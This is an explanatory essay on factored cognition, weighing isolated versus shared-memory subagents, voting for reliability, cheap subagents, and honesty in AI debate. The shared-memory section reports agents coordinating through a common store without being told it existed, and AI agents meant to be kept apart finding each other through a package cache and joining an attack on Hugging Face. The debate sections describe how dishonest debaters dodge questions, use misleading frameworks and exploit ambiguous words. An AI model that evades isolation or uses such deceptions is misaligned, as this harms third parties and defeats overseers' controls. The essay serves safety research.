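Workers share out a budget much as they do in Ought's workspaces, and each look or message uses one unit. Nobody can change a message once it exists, so a worker that asks for a sorted list gets a new list and the old one stays the same. Questioning a worker likewise creates a copy that remembers the exchange and leaves the original unchanged. Christiano thinks this matters because a worker that could alter shared data would need to know how everyone else planned to use it.

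Meta-execution goes further than the pointers in Ought's workspaces, because it can split even a single sentence into parts that no worker reads together. Christiano imagines a worker that fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The worker might instead receive "the sentence with list of words [x]", with a separate copy holding each word and answering questions about it. The workers might then represent the sentence as a claim that some person lacks some property, without any of them seeing the three words together.

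A worker could still produce the phrase by accident. To guard against this, workers can vary their wording at random, so that an attacker who controls the input can't count on any particular phrase coming up. The attacker would have to create a situation that makes the phrase likely despite this variation, which seems much harder than typing the phrase directly.

Persuasive arguments are a harder case, since the group eventually has to evaluate them. A worker could ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without reading any of them, and then consider whether a sequence of such steps should convince anyone. But perhaps an attacker could write a bad argument that stays convincing however abstractly the workers look at it, which would limit how secure the group could be. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure such an argument should count as bad.

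He later wrote in a note added to his proposal that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note.

### What workers lose by seeing less

Some skills can't be split among workers. Wei Dai, who discussed many of Christiano's proposals with him, gave the example of translation. A person who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one, but she can't explain most of what she knows, so she can't divide it among other people. She can't use her skill if no worker may see the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds of amplification the system might not know French at all and could only suggest looking in a dictionary.

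He is more optimistic about images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports that claim by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may check. He found that the honest player could win quite easily. But the game works when people know what makes something a cat. One commenter objected that most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

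Christiano responds to the translation problem by suggesting that the group can get lost skills back from outside sources, such as a human translator, as long as it has learned to use them well. In the drug case, an experienced nurse may see at a glance that a patient is getting worse without knowing how she can tell. The workers can't reproduce her judgement from fragments, but they can ask what she thinks and how often she has been right. She still sees the whole patient, so she can still be fooled, but the other workers can treat her opinion as evidence and doubt it. Christiano acknowledges that the benefits of outside sources have to be weighed against their risks. He also leaves open whether such restricted workers would keep enough general ability to solve hard problems together.

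Another suggestion is to let high-bandwidth workers design the low-bandwidth system, since people may not be clever enough to design it themselves. A tree of $10^{15}$ workers might finish the design without encountering an attack, even if a tree of $10^{20}$ would encounter one first. But if the smaller tree were corrupted, its design could contain an attack on the people checking it.

Vaniver's objections apply even to high-bandwidth workers. Whenever one worker hands over to another, it has to write down everything the next one needs, which is inefficient when there is a lot to write and impossible when there is too much. If each answer is at most a page long, no worker can deliver a 300-page report. Workers could assemble the report from pages written by others, but then no worker reads the whole report, and nonsense can go unnoticed.

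Workers in different branches of a tree also can't communicate directly. An engineer designing a car might sketch each part, discover that the engine needs more room, and go back to change the body. If separate workers design the engine and the body, the request for more room has to go up to their common parent and then down to a new worker. Workers in different branches may also repeat each other's work without knowing it.

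Vaniver adds that James Clerk Maxwell did much less science after losing most of his memory, even though he kept notes, and that workers in a tree don't even have notes. The story seems to be about Michael Faraday, since Maxwell died at 48, but the point is the same either way.

Another critic of factored cognition compares a worker to a colleague who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves. In a normal meeting, someone may stay silent for half an hour, then speak up because a suggestion reminds her of something she tried last week. The worker who read the kidney tests might have known that one antifungal makes such tests unreliable, but that worker has gone by the time anyone mentions an antifungal.

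Ought tested isolation on people by having them judge arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some of the bad arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

### Shared memory

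Isolation is also practical because nobody has to think about everything at once. If a program of 900,000 lines divides neatly into three parts, each team only needs a short description of how the other two parts behave. But many projects don't divide so neatly. If a company gives its iPhone and Android apps to two isolated teams, the second team has to redo design work it could have copied from the first.

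Shared memory allows that kind of copying. It also lets the car's engineers react to each other's changes, which is why Vaniver considers it a partial solution. But it weakens his honesty criterion, because a worker can also influence the others through what it writes there.

This can happen even when nobody tells the workers that the notebook is shared. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store intermediate results. The prompts described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents had halves of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, which total 34, and multiply the result by a number it didn't have. The second could work out that number, 39, but didn't have the 34. Each saved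 its half, checked the store again, found an entry labelled with the name of the number it was missing, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

The team built the experiment twice, the second time with another researcher working from a written description. With a shared store, both agents got the joint answer right in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they never did. When the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

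The agents may not have realised that anyone else was there, since the store didn't show who had written what. They worked on the questions they were given and wrote in plain text that an operator could read, so they arguably met both clauses of Vaniver's criterion, yet they weren't isolated. If the pharmacist relies on isolation for security, a limit of 38 words per question won't protect a worker that can fetch more from a store. One worker could copy the advertisement into its notes, where all the others could read it.

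Agents have already used such a channel to do harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during its evaluations discovered each other through a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an independent count of about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers recommend treating any shared storage as a communication channel by separating it where possible, keeping each agent's entries under its own names, and logging all of it.

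### Isolated and shared contexts in current systems

Developers of multi-agent systems also have to decide how much each agent can see, though their aim is usually accuracy and speed. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes early systems in which agents had separate memories and sent each other messages. These agents didn't interfere with each other, but they duplicated work, had to communicate a lot, and each had only fragments of the context. Shared memory reduced these problems, but it filled up with clutter, agents competed to write to it, and often nothing controlled which agents could see what.

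Some of the strongest results for isolation come from limiting what the coordinator sees. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) tested a system in which a lead model steers several agents and concentrates on one agent's context at a time, so that the others' work doesn't interfere. This raised the accuracy of its guidance by 17.2 percentage points with three agents and 20.4 points with five, as graded by a model. With three agents, the lead model read 654 tokens on average, compared with 1,361 in the ordinary system. The gains were larger in earlier tests with scripted agents, reaching 69 points with ten.

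Filtering a shared memory also helps. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), one filter controls what agents can write to the memory and another controls what each agent sees of it. Without either filter, accuracy fell by 2.56 points on difficult arithmetic problems and by 6.25 points on programming problems. The researchers attribute these drops to irrelevant material diluting the information each agent uses.

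Sharing works better on tasks whose parts depend on each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, with a shared context where they could publish partial results. The pairs finished 1.54 times as fast as a single agent when the model was GPT-6 Astra, and 2.02 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. When the agents could only send each other messages, the speedups fell to 1.09 and 1.03, and Astra's accuracy dropped by 3.0 points. When they could publish results only after finishing a subtask, the pair was slightly slower than one agent. This is like Vaniver's car, since an agent that needs the other's result has to wait for the finished version when it could have started from a partial one. But even in the slower setups the agents could message each other, which workers in a tree can't do, so the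 experiment doesn't measure the full effect of isolation.

A single agent that sees everything often does as well as a team of agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving each side the same number of thinking tokens. Across three model families, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless something impaired its use of the context. The researchers conclude that many of the reported advantages of teams come from extra computation or from how the teams handle context.

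*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple model of when splitting helps. Suppose a task has $W$ independent branches of $L$ steps each, every step adds $k$ tokens to the context, and each extra token makes later steps slightly more error-prone, at a rate $\lambda$. An agent that does everything in one growing context accumulates an error of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k (WL)^2$$

With a fresh context for each branch, the error grows in proportion to $W$ instead of $W^2$, but each branch also adds an error $h$ from information lost in the handoff. If the worker checking five medicines makes 1 unit of error when checking one of them in a fresh context, checking all five in one context produces 25 units, while checking them separately produces 5 units plus $5h$. Splitting is therefore better as long as $h$ is less than 4 units, which is probably true for five separate medicines. For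 a textbook whose later chapters build on the earlier ones, $h$ could be very large, and the branches wouldn't be independent anyway.

In this model, a single agent that clears its context between medicines does as well as five agents. A developer who only wants accuracy might accept that, but Christiano wouldn't if the agent kept notes that could carry an attack from one medicine to the next.

These systems also show each agent far more than a low-bandwidth worker could see. Even the 654 tokens in the isolated design are about 500 words, and Christiano already considers 38 words fairly unsafe. Anthropic's 2023 experiment comes closest to testing the security argument. Hiding a user's wrong suggestion from the copies of the model that answered subquestions more than halved the damage it did. But a casual suggestion is a very weak attack.

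## How small and cheap can subagents be?

A worker who gets ten minutes with one short question is cheap as well as isolated, and low cost was part of the original plan. Developers can afford thousands of ten-minute examples at a few dollars each, but nobody can collect thousands of examples of what a person does with ten years. Developers also don't need a theory of intelligence, because they only have to record what people do and train the model on those records.

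But a hard question may take a great many short pieces of work, and one bad piece can spoil the rest.

### What a tree of workers costs

Suppose the pharmacist asks four subquestions, each worker below her asks four more, and this continues for six levels. Including her, the number of workers is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 + 4^6 = 5{,}461$$

At ten minutes each, the workers spend about 910 hours on one question about one patient. If each piece of work costs $3, the answer costs about $16,000. A seventh level would raise the total to 21,845 workers and about 3,640 hours.

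Distillation stops this growth by replacing the lower levels with a model. Suppose each round of training takes 10,000 examples. For each example, a person works for ten minutes and gets four subanswers from the current model, which adds almost no human work. Seven rounds, covering the pharmacist and the six levels below her, take about 11,700 hours. That is as much human work as thirteen trees of people, but the finished model can then answer questions about any number of patients. Adding another level takes about 1,700 more hours, once, whereas in a tree of people it would quadruple the work for every question.

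The 10,000 figure is invented, and the real number would depend on how hard the task is to learn. Distillation also doesn't correct mistakes, since each model is trained on its predecessor's wrong answers along with the right ones.

### When every answer has to be right

If each worker is wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong answer spoils the result, the whole tree succeeds with probability $0.99^{5461}$, or about $10^{-24}$. A real tree is more likely to succeed, because some answers barely matter and the pharmacist may notice an absurd one. Still, Ought points out that every extra call to a worker raises the chance of a failure somewhere.

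EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, saw this happen with GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. When the model worked in steps, its accuracy was 66% with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to give the answer at once, its accuracy was 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem into steps helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly with more nesting.

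The usual remedy is to ask several workers the same question and take the majority answer. With three workers, the majority is wrong only if at least two workers are wrong, which happens with probability $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3$, or about 0.03%.

| Workers per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that the whole tree is right | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About $10^{-24}$ | 910 |
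| 3 | 0.03% | 20% | 2,730 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 95% | 4,550 |

So five times the work turns near-certain failure into probable success, as long as the workers' mistakes are independent.

Christiano calls the general problem reliability amplification: combining agents that usually work into a group that works more often. He was mostly thinking of workers that stop cooperating by chance, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary mistakes. Each round of amplification makes the problem worse, because an answer that draws on four others can go wrong in five places. If the pharmacist and her four helpers each have a 1% error rate, her combined answer is wrong 4.9% of the time. If the model simply learned to reproduce those answers, the error rate would reach 19% after the next round and 57% after another.

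If three such teams vote before the model learns from the result, the error rate falls from 4.9% to 0.7%, which is below the model's original error rate. After another round it is about 0.4%, so the system becomes both more capable and more reliable. But this only works if the original error rate is already low. If it is 10%, the teams are wrong 41% of the time, and voting only reduces this to 37%.

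Voting also needs answers that can match. Two pharmacists might both be right even though one recommends half a dose every day and the other a full dose every second day. In Christiano's extreme case, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%.

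He proposes that three agents talk, make one suggestion each, and then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. The discussion uses time they could have spent on the question. An agent much cleverer than the other two might also talk them into something bad. On a task with many steps, the agents need a shared plan, since picking one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands.

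As another remedy, Ought suggests keeping every workspace open after the worker has replied, so that later workers can make small improvements. Each correction flags the answers that relied on the old version. Someone could then add the medicine on page 212 without restarting the tree. It isn't clear how to decide which workspace most needs another look, and Ought left open exactly how this approach connects with reliability amplification.

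### Do copies make the same mistakes?

After distillation, the voters are copies of one model and share the same gaps in knowledge, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the model always gets one particular question in a thousand wrong, a tree of 5,461 questions has about a 0.4% chance of containing none of these, and adding voters doesn't improve that chance. Voting also increases the error rate on questions that the copies usually get wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

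*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) writes the error rate after voting as

$$e_{\text{eff}} = f(\rho, m) \cdot e$$

where $e$ is the original error rate, $m$ is the number of samples and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. At $\rho = 1$, the factor $f$ is 1 and voting achieves nothing. Copies do vary in practice, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Voting among samples from a single model raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, so those errors must have been fairly independent.

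Even when the voters are different models, they tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency was stronger among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

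If errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a special case. When errors are correlated, variety can matter more than accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a panel of strong models, nearly all from the GPT family, gets a question wrong that a weaker but more varied panel gets right. The pharmacist may likewise learn more from a mediocre worker of a different kind than from a fifth copy of her best one.

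### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models that try to write out a whole solution usually succeed with five or six disks but almost always fail with more.

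The team gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confusion. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, but the rate was closer to one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

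Let $p$ be the chance that one answer is right, $s$ the number of steps and $k$ the lead required. If errors are independent and each step has only one tempting wrong answer, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For the drug tree, with $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, this gives 99.4%. It takes only about 3.06 answers per question on average, because the system collects more only when the first three disagree. This is more reliable than collecting five answers every time, and it uses fewer answers. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

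The same model predicts that larger pieces of work are much more expensive. A worker who makes 100 moves at 99% accuracy gets them all right only 37% of the time, and two workers who slip will probably slip in different places, so few of their answers will match in a vote. Meyerson and colleagues therefore favour the smallest pieces possible. They also expect tiny tasks to be safer, because each worker sees little of the world, is easy for developers to audit, and has few chances to collude.

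Several things made the puzzle easy to split. Everything a worker needs to know fits in a few lines. The researchers supplied a strategy that determines every move, so the workers didn't have to plan or decide which subquestions to ask. Each move has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to count. The moves are also about equally hard, although one took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

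Another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, shows how much this last condition matters. The player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces by sliding and jumping them, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also supplied the strategy and gave each move to a separate call. With the reasoning model o4-mini, this failed beyond $n = 11$, or 143 moves. Most moves were easy, but at $n = 12$ and above the model got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so voting chose the wrong move. A worker that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier worker made a mistake, so later workers don't recover from it.

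Their solution gives workers slightly more to do. If several copies agree on the next move, the system accepts it. If they disagree, it has copies plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then chooses the next move by a vote among these plans. Planning ahead helps because a bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini reached $n = 13$, or 195 moves. The system still accepts a mistake if all the copies initially agree on it.

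Different moves were hard for different models, which suggests that a mixed panel would help more here than it did with Colombian law. Perhaps models are less likely to make the same errors when carrying out instructions than when recalling facts. The drug question involves both.

### Cheap subagents in products

Commercial and experimental systems now often put an expensive model in charge of cheaper ones. The potential saving is large because most of a tree's workers are at the bottom. In the tree of 5,461 workers, 4,096 (75%) are at the lowest level. If a small model did their work at a twentieth of the price, the whole tree would cost about 71% less.

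*Delegent* (2026) applies this idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A leading model manages the task and writes instructions, while small models on a local computer do the searching and coding. Each small model starts with a fresh context and returns only a final report, so the leading model's context stays short.

Subagents can sometimes be very small. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the sizes of both the lead model and its subagents on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require web searches and other tools. When a lead model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0 with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 with subagents of 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the size of the subagents mattered more. The researchers conclude that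 planning limits these systems more than the quality of the subagents does. But the system failed most of the tasks with either size of subagent, so the result may not hold for systems that do well.

A lead model can also learn to match the subagent to the task. *AOrchestra* (2026) repeatedly revised its lead model's instructions based on past results and costs. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and the average cost per task fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

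A small, cheap model can be a poor choice of lead. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a smaller Qwen model often cost more to run as the lead than a much larger one and still did worse. Weak leads tended to need more exchanges with their workers and to repeat work. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored models on how reliably they delegate. The two best models scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the fast, cheap ones scored 0.42 to 0.45. The paper concludes that letting a model delegate mostly produces failures if the model is below a certain level of ability.

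Even good models delegate at the wrong times. *MS-Eval* (2026) tested several ways of organising subagents. One version planned first and called subagents in 61% of the tasks that didn't need them. Another, with general-purpose subagents, failed to call them in 53% of the tasks that did. With nearly perfect decisions about when to delegate, the system worked more efficiently but didn't necessarily get more tasks right, and it still cost substantially more than a single agent. Kimi K3 was the only model that did better than a single agent on accuracy, efficiency and cost together.

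Some models seem to delegate out of habit. On the tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, at an average of 4.9 per task, but scored 0.8 points lower than in the comparison setup. *APEX-Accounting* attributes the heavy delegation to the model's preference, since it didn't come with better results.

These products nearly reverse the original proposal. Factored cognition was meant to build a capable system out of weak workers that people could trust. In *Delegent* and similar systems, the least transparent model chooses the questions for the small models and combines their answers. These systems are good evidence that a capable model can delegate work to cheap ones, but cheap models are sufficient partly because the model directing them is already capable.

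### Trials with people

The early experiments had no expert in charge. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

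The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug stayed in the code until the end. Ten minutes was too little time to find it in a problem of that size. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. Turns went better when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for whoever came next.

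Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem. That is enough time for many of the players to have solved a problem alone. But the turns were unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The players were also inexperienced at working this way, and the organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. They think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they don't draw a firm conclusion about factored cognition. The relay is also a poor model of a tree, because it is a single chain in which everyone sees the original problem.

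Ought's (2020) experiment on arguments about film reviews, in which participants judged steps in isolation, came closer to a tree. An expert who had read the review wrote a claim that was almost certainly either true or false, along with an argument for it, and a second expert added quotations against it. At least four participants judged each step. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid, so one bad judgement could make it reject a true claim, just as one wrong answer could ruin the drug tree.

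The analysis covered 49 claims and used 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when participants saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had an extra layer of subclaims. However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each depth, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The experiment couldn't show that the extra layer made a real difference.

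Most of the false claims that got through did so because participants overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review and wouldn't fit into a short quotation. A worker who judges one page of the medical record could make the same mistake.

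Summarising books proved easier to split, because a book already comes in order. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one remained. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average score for summaries written by people, about 5% of the time, and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time. The summaries often read like lists of events. A theme that runs through the whole book can get lost when each worker sees only one section.

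### Do hard problems split?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a more fundamental problem than inexperienced players. He accepts that some work splits very well, as on assembly lines and in markets where many firms sell interchangeable parts. But people worked out those divisions for particular products, and he doubts that anyone can divide problems in general. A plan to make AI safe by splitting up problems has to split each subproblem too, and then the subproblems of those, so one important piece that can't be split is enough to block the whole plan.

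Wentworth doesn't regard the success of big teams at difficult tasks as a counterexample. A group of a hundred people can do anything that one person can do in a month by letting one of them spend the month on it, but factored cognition has to work without anyone doing a large share of the thinking. He also expects some failures of human institutions to carry over, because the workers in these proposals imitate people.

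Flashes of mathematical intuition are a common example of thinking that doesn't split into smaller tasks. Srinivasa Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and see at once that the answer was a continued fraction, without being able to say how he knew. Experts develop their abilities through years of practice, and a tree of ten-minute workers has no obvious way to develop new ones. The tree could use experts as its workers, but then it would be limited to the intuitions they already had.

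In mathematics, at least, the group may not need to reproduce the flash of insight. If one worker guesses an answer, others can try to prove it in small steps, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the worker arrived at the guess. This helps less when the only evidence for a guess is the guesser's track record, as with the nurse who can tell at a glance that a patient is getting worse.

Supporters of factored cognition also reply that the trials with people tested a harder condition than the proposal needs. The whole relay used 288 turns for 40 problems, fewer than the 341 workers in a single tree of four levels with four subquestions each. Supporters expected much larger trees, with models choosing some of the subquestions and stored answers saving workers from solving the same piece twice. They never expected a handful of newcomers to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. On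 this view, Ought chose difficult tasks because success would have strongly supported the approach, while failure would have left the question open.

The reply is fair, but it makes the idea hard to refute in experiments with people, since nobody can afford to hire 5,461 of them for each question. Models have largely removed that obstacle, because a million calls to a small model are now affordable. Researchers can therefore test large trees directly, and the harder part is finding a good way to split the problem. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether some important problems have no such split, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

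In a preliminary experiment, the subagents themselves chose how to divide the task. Some copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the simpler problems. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to divide, because multiplication has had a textbook method for centuries.

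## Do debaters have to be honest?

Asking five workers the same question catches accidental errors, but it doesn't help if all five gain by misleading the pharmacist. Debaters can be in that position, because they are rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not what they say is true. Debate researchers look for rules under which honesty wins, rather than trying to give debaters honest motives. They rely on training to find whatever strategy wins under those rules.

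### Honesty as a winning strategy

A debate theorem generally has this form: under certain rules, with a judge who follows certain instructions, a debater that simply answers honestly does at least as well as a debater with any other strategy. If $h$ is the honest strategy and both sides have the same options, the claim is

$$P(h \text{ beats } d) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every strategy } d$$

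Two honest debaters are then in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching strategies. If honesty wins *more* than half the time against every dishonest strategy, no dishonest strategy can be the best one, since an honest opponent would usually beat it. If some dishonest strategies only tie with honesty, training gives debaters no incentive to abandon them.

A developer doesn't need to have an honest strategy before using debate. If the theorem holds, they can reward winning without knowing which debater is honest, and still expect training to move towards honesty. This is a reply to one critic, who asked why anyone with an honest strategy would bother with a debate when they could just ask the honest debater.

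The theorem doesn't show that training will make debaters honest. A judge might prefer complete honesty to any lie but have no consistent preference between a debater that lies in nine statements out of ten and one that lies in eight. Two dishonest debaters would then learn little from playing each other. A possible reply is that the debater with more blatant lies tends to get caught first, which rewards debaters for lying less, but this depends on the judge punishing a lie even when it hardly matters to the question.

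### Tricks that worked on human judges

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people, in which an honest expert and a dishonest one argued about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early debates, in free text, didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

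The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject by asking a new one. In response, the team made each round focus on a single disputed claim from the previous round, so that the outcome depended on one small point.

The judge also had to decide which side's position was better, rather than whether a statement was true. Hardly any useful answers are strictly true. "This drug is safe at half the usual dose" is false for someone who takes it with a bottle of whisky, and a judge who only asks whether the statement is true might reject it for that reason. When the judge compares positions, an opponent who points out this exception also needs a better answer to win. The rule also allows for the imprecision that honest debaters can't avoid when they have only a few hundred characters.

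A third trick was to choose a misleading framework and fill it with true claims. Suppose a debater says that a drug is safe if it doesn't interact with the patient's other medicines and the patient's liver is healthy, and then proves both points. Both are true, but the framework leaves out the kidneys. When the dishonest side spoke first, the honest side often spent the debate attacking this framework and never got to present its own. Under the new rules, both debaters give their answers and supporting claims at the same time, and then both raise objections. An objection can target the structure of an argument as well as its individual claims, so the honest debater can argue that the two points don't prove the drug is safe.

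### Cross-examination

These rules left a problem with ambiguous words. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the drug is safe for the patient at the usual dose, and argues:

1. The patient's clearance of the drug is normal. (Clearance is how fast the body removes a drug.)
2. If clearance is normal, the usual dose is safe.

"Clearance" could mean removal by the liver or by the whole body. The liver removes the drug at the normal rate but accounts for only 20% of total removal, and the whole body removes it at about 47% of the normal rate. Claim 1 is true if the word refers to the liver, and claim 2 is true if it refers to the whole body, but no single meaning makes both true. The opponent says it meant the liver when the honest debater attacks claim 1, and the whole body when the honest debater attacks claim 2.

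The honest debater could explain the ambiguity, but the explanation would use up the judge's limited reading time, and a harder question might contain dozens of ambiguous words. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a separate copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the argument. For example, it can ask, "Does 'clearance' mean removal by the liver or by the whole body?" The copy has no information about which claim the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that helps its side.

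- If the copy answers "the liver", the honest debater attacks claim 2, because a healthy liver can't make up for failing kidneys.
- If the copy answers "the whole body", the honest debater attacks claim 1 and shows that the true rate is 47%.
- If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to present. A copy can refuse to answer, but the debater will find it hard to rely on "clearance" later, since its opponent can show the judge the refusal.

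People can't make copies of themselves, so the team needed substitutes. One idea was for debaters to work in pairs, with one partner staying out of the room until someone wanted to check a definition. The other side would win if it could tell the two partners' definitions apart. A reader pointed out that debaters who were about to lose would always demand this test, because guessing at random would give them a 50% chance of winning.

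Under cross-examination, a debater does best if its copies all agree with each other but its opponent can't predict what they'll say, and the opponent is usually another copy of the same model. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle down. Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument is so long that neither debater can find the flaw.

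### Do the judge's instructions carry too much weight?

Judges in these trials were supposed to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater caught lying therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. The assumption will often be false, but this doesn't affect which strategy is best as long as honesty beats every form of dishonesty.

A critic argued that such instructions hide most of the difficulty. The natural instruction, to choose the answer that seems most likely to be true, can fail even on a simple sum. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and the question is the total of 3, 8, 5, 2, 9, 4, 7 and 6. The honest debater says 44, explaining that the first four numbers make 18 and the last four make 26. The liar says 45 and refuses to explain. The judge can't check the honest debater's subtotals, so they don't help much, and each one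 gives the liar something else to attack. If the judge has learned that the first speaker is usually right, he may simply believe that speaker, and then neither debater has a reason to break the sum into parts.

Making the first provable falsehood lose doesn't solve this, because the liar can avoid saying anything provable.

Christiano replied that the judge's trust should depend on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, the judge makes his best guess. With $N+1$ rounds left and no challenges, the judge assumes that each debater could defend its statements in a debate of $N$ rounds. If a debater challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim and the verdict depends only on it. If one debater supports its answer and the other won't, the one that does wins.

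Under these instructions, the liar has to say which half is wrong. It might say that the last four numbers add up to 27. The honest debater says the two pairs in that half add up to 13 and 13, the liar says 13 and 14, and the judge checks the disputed pair by adding 7 and 6.

Christiano conceded that the assumption is wrong early in training, when debaters can't yet defend much. He also called it an open research question how much a judge should infer from the fact that a claim would survive $N$ more rounds. He didn't think greater precision was urgent, because in practice the debater with simple, well-supported arguments usually won. This seems a good answer for sums, where a wrong total means at least one half is wrong. But a claim like "The benefits outweigh the risks for this patient" is harder to split this way, and a judge may need a lot of guidance about what counts as a better argument.

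### Early experiments

Most early trials used reading comprehension, in a design that *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge can't see, and they can show the judge quotations that the system certifies as genuine. The trials compare debate with "consultancy", where the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. A judge who guesses gets half the questions right in either case.

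The first debates of this kind had only one or two turns and didn't significantly help judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate worked in 2023 when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

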